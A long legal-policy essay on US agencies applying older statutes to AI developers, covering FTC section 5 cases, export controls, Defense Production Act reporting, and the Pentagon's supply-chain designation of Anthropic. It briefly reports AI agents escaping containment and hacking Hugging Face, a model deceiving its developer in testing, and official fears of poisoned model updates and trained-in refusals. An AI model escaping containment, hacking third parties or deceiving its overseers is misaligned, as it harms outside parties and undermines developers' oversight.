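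Supporters of preemption have some precedent. In 2004 the FCC stopped Minnesota from regulating Vonage, an internet calling company, as a local phone company. It found that nobody could reliably separate calls within the state from the rest, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the decision. AI developers could make a similar argument, since they usually offer the same model in every state and may find it impractical to follow 50 sets of rules. Vonage carried phone calls, however, so the FCC could easily show that the service was communication by wire.

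The Eighth Circuit went further in 2018, holding that state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of leaving such services unregulated. Under that view, the FCC could preempt state AI laws without writing a standard of its own, if a court accepted that AI models are information services. Justice Clarence Thomas doubted in 2019 that a policy of not regulating is federal law that can displace state law. The Eighth Circuit's position is also hard to reconcile with the later rulings on broadband, so it is a risky basis for a national rule.

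The FCC's recent account of its own powers makes preempting state AI laws even harder. When its Space Bureau refused to consider the light from Reflect Orbital's mirror, it relied partly on a 1986 Supreme Court case about preemption. The FCC had tried to override state rules on how telephone companies depreciated their equipment, and the Court's full sentence says that an agency without power cannot act, "let alone pre-empt" a valid state law. If the FCC has no authority over a mirror on a satellite it licenses, it would struggle to explain its authority over software it doesn't license.

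The president can't give the FCC the missing authority, because an executive order can only direct agencies to use powers they already have. In comments described in EPIC (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that Congress gave the FCC no jurisdiction to preempt state AI rules. The president's order only requires the FCC to determine "whether" to adopt a standard, so the agency could open the proceeding, collect comments and conclude that it lacks the power.

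Congress could provide the authority that the FCC lacks, and in March 2026 the White House asked it for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, before the Democrats' takeover of the House in January, Trahan released a revised approach in which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force.

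## The Federal Trade Commission: consumer protection law applied to AI

The FCC has trouble finding a provision that covers AI developers, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had one since 1938. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices whatever the industry or technology, with exceptions mainly for banks, airlines, common carriers and most genuine nonprofits. But the FTC does not license products, so companies can release them without its permission. It usually acts after the harm has occurred, against one company at a time, and has to prove a violation if the company contests the case.

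### The tests for deception and unfairness

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading point is material, meaning that it probably affects what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also doesn't have to find a particular customer who believed the claim, as Free Press (2026), a media policy group, noted in comments to the agency.

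Unfairness is harder for the FTC to prove than deception. Under a 1994 amendment, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no claims about its product.

Congress adopted the test after lawmakers thought the agency had overreached. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and the Washington Post's editorial board mocked the plan as the work of a "great national nanny", as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. In 1980 Congress barred the agency from regulating children's advertising as unfair. The 1994 amendment also stopped the FTC from relying mainly on public policy when it calls a practice unfair. Since 1975, the FTC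 has had to follow unusually slow procedures to write rules under section 5, which is one reason it works mostly through individual cases.

Those cases had already made the FTC a de facto regulator of data security before it turned to AI. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the computers of the hotel company Wyndham three times and stole payment card data from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC sued, arguing that Wyndham's poor security was an unfair practice. Wyndham replied that Congress would not have passed specific data-security laws if the agency already had the power to regulate data security, an argument that had helped defeat the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco. The Third Circuit rejected this argument in 2015 because those laws gave the FTC extra duties and powers and did not conflict with section 5.

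### The main AI cases

| Company | Conduct the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its facial recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance; deletion of the photos and of models built from them |
| DoNotPay, 2024 | It sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one | $193,000; a notice to past subscribers; no such claims without evidence |
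| Rytr, 2024 | Its writing tool could produce fake customer reviews | Ban on selling review-writing services, which the FTC cancelled in December 2025 |
| A media company and two marketing firms, 2026 | They claimed that their AI targeted advertising by listening to people's conversations | About $930,000 in total, plus restrictions on future conduct |

Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. When a camera seemed to match a shopper with someone on the company's list of suspected shoplifters, employees received an alert, and some followed, searched or publicly accused the shopper. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores for one person on the list. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not check the system's accuracy before using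 it, and that false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations.

The Rite Aid case is the best example of section 5 being applied to a failure to test an AI system. It also protected people who had not bought the system and may not have known it was there. But the FTC brought the case 11 years after Rite Aid installed the first cameras and three years after it stopped using them. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years into the five-year ban.

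The FTC had an easier task with DoNotPay because it could rely on the company's own advertising. DoNotPay promised that one feature would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. In a similar 2026 advertising case, the FTC said the "Active Listening" service actually relied on email lists resold from data brokers, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (September 15, 2026)* (2026). The FTC needs little technical understanding of AI in cases like these, because it only has to show that the product didn't do what the seller claimed. It announced the DoNotPay and Rytr cases in a 2024 sweep called "Operation AI Comply", which targeted five companies. As the law firm Reed Smith noted, FTC staff described three of the five as old-fashioned schemes selling deceptive business opportunities.

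All the companies in the table settled, so no judge ruled on whether section 5 covered their conduct. The FCC's debris rules have also escaped court review because satellite operators avoid challenging them, but the operators do so to protect their next license application, while the FTC's targets settle to avoid an expensive lawsuit.

### How the FTC reversed itself on Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature for drafting reviews, and some subscribers had used it to generate hundreds or thousands of them. In September 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 to accuse the company of an unfair practice and of giving its customers the means to deceive people. Rytr settled without litigation.

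On December 22, 2025, the FTC voted 2–0 to cancel the settlement. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024, was now chairman. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), he and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only members of the five-seat commission.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the 2024 complaint had never described a violation. According to the order, courts hold a supplier responsible for its customers' deception when it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows (or has reason to know) that a customer will use the product illegally. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew of any misuse, or even that anyone had published a fake review. Ferguson had warned in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and word processors.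 On unfairness, the two commissioners found no evidence of injury and none for the claim that the feature had almost no legitimate use.

These objections are fairly strong. The FTC had little more than a count of drafts against Rytr, whereas in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) it had evidence of widespread fraud and of the company's knowledge of it. Neovi ran a website that let people create checks without proving that they controlled the bank account. The Ninth Circuit held the company liable for unfairness on that evidence, even though the thieves were its customers.

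The change had a policy reason as well as a legal one. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, described the Rytr decision as the first FTC action to carry out that instruction.

Section 5 did not change between 2024 and 2025, but the FTC reached opposite conclusions about the same company and the same facts within 15 months. No judge reviewed either decision, because Rytr agreed to both the settlement and its cancellation. Each time the FCC changed its position on net neutrality, it had to complete a rulemaking and defend the result in court, whereas the FTC needed only a six-page order to reverse itself. A broad standard enforced through settlements therefore lets an agency act quickly against a new technology, but it also lets the agency's later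 leadership undo that action just as quickly.

The reversal left the ban on fake reviews in place. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) reported that the agency also sent companies letters about complying with its 2024 rule against fake reviews. The firm saw a shift from policing the tool to policing the person who publishes the review.

### What the FTC can order, and what it can't

The FTC's most distinctive remedy for AI is ordering a company to delete its models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models trained on users' photos without proper consent, and it used the same remedy against Rite Aid. A company that has to delete its model loses much of what it gained from breaking the law. But the remedy is easiest to justify when the training data was obtained unlawfully, so it is harder to use against a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained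 data. It also can't recall copies of a model the public has already downloaded.

FTC orders about future conduct have to be specific. LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had exposed a file with information on about 9,300 patients through file-sharing software. The FTC ordered it to adopt a "reasonably designed" security program. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order because it did not identify any specific act the company had to stop. An order requiring an AI developer to make its models reasonably safe could fail for the same reason, so the FTC would have to specify the tests or safeguards it wanted.

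The biggest gap in the FTC's authority is its limited power to make companies pay. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. For decades it got around this by asking federal judges to make companies repay their customers. It relied on section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets courts issue a "permanent injunction". The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's payday-lending companies had misled borrowers about their loans, so that someone who borrowed $300 could end up repaying $975, and a judge had ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The Court ruled unanimously that an injunction covers future conduct and doesn't include repayment for past conduct.

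The FTC can still seek repayment under section 19 of the Act. It usually has to show that the company broke a specific FTC rule, or win a case before the agency and then convince a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The second route may work against a seller of fake AI products, though it fits poorly when a developer was careless but honest. Companies sometimes agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did. The House passed a bill in 2021 to restore the power that *AMG* took away, but it did not become law.

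The FTC can collect more than $50,000 for each violation of an existing order. In practice, a first case often serves as an expensive warning, and serious penalties come if the company violates the resulting order. Even then, a company may avoid a fine. Rite Aid, which was in bankruptcy, settled without paying one after the FTC said its facial recognition program violated a 2010 data security order.

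### The proposed statement on state AI laws

The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws gave the FTC until March 11, 2026 to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Tech Policy Press. The agency published a proposal on July 1. The commissioners had approved the nine-page document 2–0, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

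The FTC assumes that people generally use AI systems to get accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers a system toward some other goal may be deceiving them. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC applied this reasoning even to a company that steers its system to comply with a state law. Its example was the original version of Colorado's AI act, since replaced, which required measures against algorithmic discrimination. On the FTC's theory, if a developer adjusts a hiring tool's scores to avoid discriminating against some applicants, as a state law requires, and doesn't tell the employers who use it, the developer may have broken federal law, so the state law must give way.

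This stretches the idea of deception. The law firm Steptoe observed that the FTC would extend it from what companies claim about AI products to how they design and optimize their models. The starting assumption is also doubtful here, since an employer in Colorado probably expects its software to comply with Colorado law.

The preemption argument is weaker still, partly because the FTC accepted in its proposal that a company might avoid deceiving anyone by truthfully disclosing the aims of its model. If so, the developer of the hiring tool can comply with both laws by adjusting the scores and telling its customers. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that a company could not obey while also complying with section 5. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) argued that section 5 does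 not expressly preempt state law, and that courts have long allowed states to regulate unfair and deceptive practices alongside the FTC. The FTC therefore has roughly the opposite problem from the FCC, with clear authority over AI companies but little basis for overriding the states.

Free speech is another obstacle. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". An agency that decides which outputs count as accurate would have to take positions on disputed subjects.

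Comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31, and by early December the agency had apparently not issued a final version. Finalizing the statement might not change much, since a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can issue, as the law firm BCLP (2026) noted. A company sued by Colorado could cite it as a defense, but the judge would decide independently whether federal law preempts the state's.

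### Chatbots, safety incidents and the limits of section 5

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies about AI chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the subjects included how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm to children before and after release. The FTC rarely sees a company's tests before something goes wrong.

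A study can't require a company to change anything, though. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, entered bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty attorneys general then asked for protections for its users' private chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states pointed out that the company's restrictions on some features for minors were voluntary and that a buyer could undo them.

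The FTC's most ambitious AI investigation concerns the developers of frontier models. It began in the summer of 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Less than two weeks later, on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify.

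The probe is compatible with Ferguson's earlier objection to punishing Rytr for what others might do with its tool, though it looks like a sharp turn. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* traces the change to incidents such as one in which AI agents that OpenAI had failed to contain properly hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI was running those agents itself, whereas Rytr's customers chose what to do with their drafts. Section 5 also has an advantage over the federal hacking law, which requires intentional access, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm.

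The FTC still has to prove an injury to consumers. The case would not fail merely because the owners of hacked websites are not the AI company's customers, since Neovi's victims had never dealt with Neovi either. Injury is harder to prove for the many incidents that occurred while companies were testing unreleased models. The FTC has a familiar kind of case if an agent exposed people's personal data, but no consumer suffered a loss if a model deceived its own developer and the developer caught it.

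In principle, the words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before any injury, but courts have read them cautiously. In 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed an unfairness claim against D-Link, which makes routers and cameras, because the FTC had described security flaws but no consumer harmed by them. In the LabMD case, the FTC argued that a small chance of a very large injury could be enough. The Eleventh Circuit doubted this at an early stage, finding it unreasonable to call something likely when its likelihood is low. Many AI safety researchers worry about this kind of risk, a catastrophe that may be improbable for any one model but would harm people all over the world.

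A deception claim can avoid this problem because it doesn't require an injury. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, it may have misled them. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could use this theory to enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in late September. DISH's disposal plan became binding in a similar way, but the FCC had made it part of a license. The FTC would have to show that a promise made to the government also mattered to the people buying the product. That seems feasible if the customer is a business that chose a model for its maker's safety record, and much harder if the customer is someone using a free chatbot.

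A developer can also reduce its exposure by promising less. The FTC could punish a company for skipping tests it had advertised, but if the company had never mentioned testing, the agency would have to wait for an injury or show that one was likely.

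## Defense production, export and procurement law applied to AI developers

The FTC usually needs an injury or a misleading claim before it can act against an AI company. National security laws, by contrast, let the government demand information, block an export or refuse a supplier because of harm that might happen. Between 2023 and 2026, two administrations used these laws on developers of frontier models. Congress wrote them for Korean War factories, goods that could strengthen a foreign military, and computer equipment that a hostile supplier might have sabotaged.

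### The Defense Production Act as a reporting rule

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to let the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones and expand the output of scarce materials. Later presidents also used it in civilian emergencies, for example to get ventilators made in 2020. Section 705 lets the president gather information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey industries that supply the military.

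In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 turned that survey power into a continuing duty for AI developers. Companies training or planning to train a sufficiently powerful model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protections against theft of the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The order set a provisional threshold of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

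Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for models in about 12 days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the duty permanent. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department if it planned to cross either threshold within six months, and then answer detailed questions within 30 days. The department knew of no more than 15 companies that the rule would cover.

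The department had a reasonable legal argument. Section 705 is broad, and the military has an interest in knowing whether American companies can supply reliable models and protect them from foreign spies. Critics replied that the Act is about production, and that the government was not asking anyone to produce anything. The government could also learn little about an industry's capacity from safety test results. The reporting duty was mild, though, much like the FCC's 2004 debris rules. Companies did not have to run any particular test, and a developer whose model failed every test could have complied by reporting the failures.

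The companies covered by the order had standing to challenge it, but none sued. The largest had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would share safety information voluntarily, so the order required little beyond what they had offered.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department never finished its rule, so the new administration had no regulation to repeal and no reversal to defend in court. The duty ended, but California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

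### Export controls on model weights

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses to export civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The law's main purpose is to keep these exports from strengthening hostile countries. In October 2022, the department began using its export powers to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

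In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the department extended the controls to AI models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the model was weaker than the best one with published weights. The rule had broad exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allies, and it set security standards for storing weights abroad. It would have made the department something like a licensing authority over where developers could keep their best models.

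Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, arguing that the rule would burden companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries placed in a lower tier. Most of the industry's opposition, from companies such as Nvidia and Oracle, concerned the rule's limits on chip sales. The department dropped the control on weights along with the rest of the rule, four months after announcing it and before any developer had to comply.

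A developer would have found it very hard to challenge the rule. The 2018 law exempts export controls from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public comment and allow ordinary lawsuits against agencies. A company therefore can't bring the usual claim that a rule exceeds the statute, and must rely mainly on constitutional arguments.

In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software, that requiring an export license for its source code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled again. A court might treat model weights differently, because programmers read source code to learn from it and people don't generally read weights that way.

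Since the rescission, the government's main export tool for AI has again been its controls on chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened those too, agreeing to consider sales of processors such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

Lawmakers have proposed stating the department's authority over AI more clearly. The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have named AI systems in the export statute, but it died at the end of that Congress. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreign customers who use controlled chips over the internet. Its sponsors wanted to close a gap in the law, which does not clearly treat renting time on a computer in another country as exporting it.

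### How a contract dispute became a security designation

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, influenced AI developers as a customer. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use it for work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For two years the Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security problem. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

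That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without people, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that the military, within the law, decides how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto.

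On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act this way would have been closer to its original purpose than Biden's reporting duty was, since it would have compelled a company to provide something the military wanted. But the two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger to it.

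Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

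Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3 under two procurement laws, which differ in ways that mattered in court. Both let an agency exclude a supplier after finding in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. section 3252 | 41 U.S.C. section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
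| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | The first two, plus extracting data or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product |
| Agencies that may use it | The Pentagon, for national security systems | Federal agencies generally, for information technology |
| Where Anthropic could sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
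| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, 2–1 (September 25) |

Congress passed the older law because it feared that globalized supply chains would let attackers plant malicious code in military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The newer law extended a similar power across the government, though Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, described it as rarely used. In 2026 the Pentagon used both laws against an American company over its contract terms. This was an unusual form of AI oversight because the government was trying to remove a developer's restrictions on its model rather than impose any.

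The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that under section 3252 military contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing software for a military system. The announcement still prompted more than 100 businesses to contact Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

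### What each side argued

The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that new versions might contain hidden flaws the military could not find, and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought its limits had been crossed. He argued that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to "an operational veto". He also wrote that the risk grew when the company took its complaints to the press, and again when one of its executives questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

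Anthropic answered that it could do none of this because, once Claude was running on military systems, the company could not change it, shut it down or see what users asked it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every version before approving it. The limits on warfare and surveillance were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The company had told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation in question, and had offered to help the military move to another supplier. It argued that Congress had aimed both laws at hostile infiltrators, not at a vendor that openly refused a contract term.

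### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then the government had stopped arguing that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, and that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company. Lin reasoned that many technology suppliers could sabotage an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

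Anthropic claimed that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for speaking. It had to show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. Lin found that the speech was a substantial motive, based on the government's own statements. Michael's memo cited the company's hostility "through the press", and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance".

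The burden then shifted to the government to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused quietly. The government argued that Anthropic had spoken about AI safety for years without being punished, and that it acted against the company only after Anthropic rejected the contract term. This is a fairly good argument, but the government undercut it by also saying that it feared sabotage regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, accepting the term would not have removed the risk, and the refusal alone does not explain the designation.

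Later government actions made the Pentagon's fears harder to believe. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos.

Lin also held that the Pentagon should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before designating it, because the company could easily have corrected the memo's mistake about how Claude works. Lin further ruled that the designation violated section 3252, because Anthropic was not an adversary planning covert sabotage and the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael. Congress had also required the Pentagon to explain which less intrusive measures it had considered, but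 the Pentagon's letters to congressional committees discussed none.

Lin rejected one claim, that the president had no power to order agencies to stop using Claude. The ruling also left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. It struck down only the "broad measures" that went further, which Lin had already blocked with a preliminary order on March 26, about three weeks after the formal designation.

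### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it while the case was pending, and upheld it in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

The main dispute was over "supply chain risk". Anthropic argued that a person who "otherwise manipulates" a product must have intentions like a saboteur's. The majority disagreed, as explained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. The majority read "manipulate" as arranging or controlling something skillfully, and "deny" as declining to allow something. It decided that the law is concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

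Under that reading, the Pentagon had plenty of evidence. Anthropic trains Claude to follow the company's principles, and the court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The recent dispute over a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

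Judge Lin focused on the contract limits, which Anthropic could not enforce through software, while the D.C. Circuit focused on training, which could lead Claude to refuse an order whatever the contract said. The concern about training is real, but it applies to some extent to all major developers' models, which are also trained to refuse some requests. The best-documented refusals in the California case were weak evidence about the military's version of Claude because they happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

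The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. The 2018 law normally requires an agency to give notice before it acts, but lets it postpone notice for an urgent national security interest. The judges found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterward. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the formal determination until March 19, ten days after it sued. On speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

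Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor that is willing and able to enforce limits on its product becomes a risk as soon as the Pentagon finds those limits unreasonable.

The majority has a good textual argument, because in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where it had written "an adversary" in 2010. "Extract data" also appears in the list without the word "maliciously". But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts usually read a general phrase in light of the specific examples before it. Such a broad reading of "deny" also covers a great deal of ordinary software licensing. The government answered in part that it needed the law to keep Claude out of products it buys from other contractors, which it could not do just by declining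 to buy from Anthropic. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules already dealt with subcontractors.

The rulings are partly compatible because the statutes are worded differently. Their conclusions about free speech are much harder to reconcile because they concern the same events. Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its systems, but other agencies can't enforce the president's order against Anthropic. The government's appeal of Lin's preliminary order has been on hold at the Ninth Circuit.

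On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

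Few others could have brought this challenge. The 2018 law allows a party to sue if the agency has notified it, and bars other court review. Companies that had built products on Claude could lose business because of the designation, but their trade associations took part only by filing supporting briefs.

### Why judges defer on national security

Judges have reasons to trust the executive branch more on security than on domestic regulation. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Officials have classified information and experience that judges lack, and their decisions often rest on predictions that a trial could not test. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let a review board review the merits of a security clearance denial, partly because the agency responsible for the secrets should predict whether someone might betray those secrets.

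Mistakes also seem more harmful. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. That comparison favors the government in almost any dispute with a single supplier, even when the government's reasons are weak.

*Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of statutes, so it did not end this kind of deference. The D.C. Circuit majority interpreted "manipulate" on its own and then gave "more deference" to the Pentagon's judgment that Claude posed the risk the statute describes. The more broadly the court defines the term, the more of the decision it leaves to the agency's judgment. The FCC could not expect similar deference for a prediction about net neutrality or AI developers' incident reports.

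Courts' deference to the executive branch has limits even in wartime. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, the Supreme Court said that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", a line that Lin quoted against the Pentagon. Five weeks before the Anthropic ruling, the D.C. Circuit itself held that the Pentagon had violated the rights of Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, by labeling it a Chinese military company without adequate notice. And in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a 1977 law on international emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs, although he had justified them as a response to foreign threats. But the Constitution gives the power to tax, which includes tariffs, to Congress, and these tariffs affected importers across the economy. Choosing which software the military buys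 is much closer to the decisions judges have traditionally left to the executive branch.

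## Existing regulators or a new agency for AI: the arguments and proposals

While agencies applied older laws to AI, Congress passed no law regulating frontier models. Legal scholars had debated this practice before AI. Freeman and Spence (2014) argued in *Old Statutes, New Problems* that a polarized Congress rarely updates laws for new economic or technological developments, which leaves agencies with statutes that fit the new problems poorly. Their main examples were the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which applied the Clean Air Act to greenhouse gases, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which applied a 1935 law to competitive electricity markets.

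Researchers have found that agencies seldom claim as much power as they can. An agency weighs the need for a rule against the chance that a court will strike it down or that the president or Congress will object, and sometimes it reads its own powers narrowly as a result. The FCC claimed authority over satellite debris in 2004 but disclaimed it over reflected light from satellites in 2026.

### What an old statute offers

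An agency can apply an old statute to a new technology much faster than Congress can pass a new one. The FCC applied the 1991 robocall law to AI voices less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus on any of them, partly because President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

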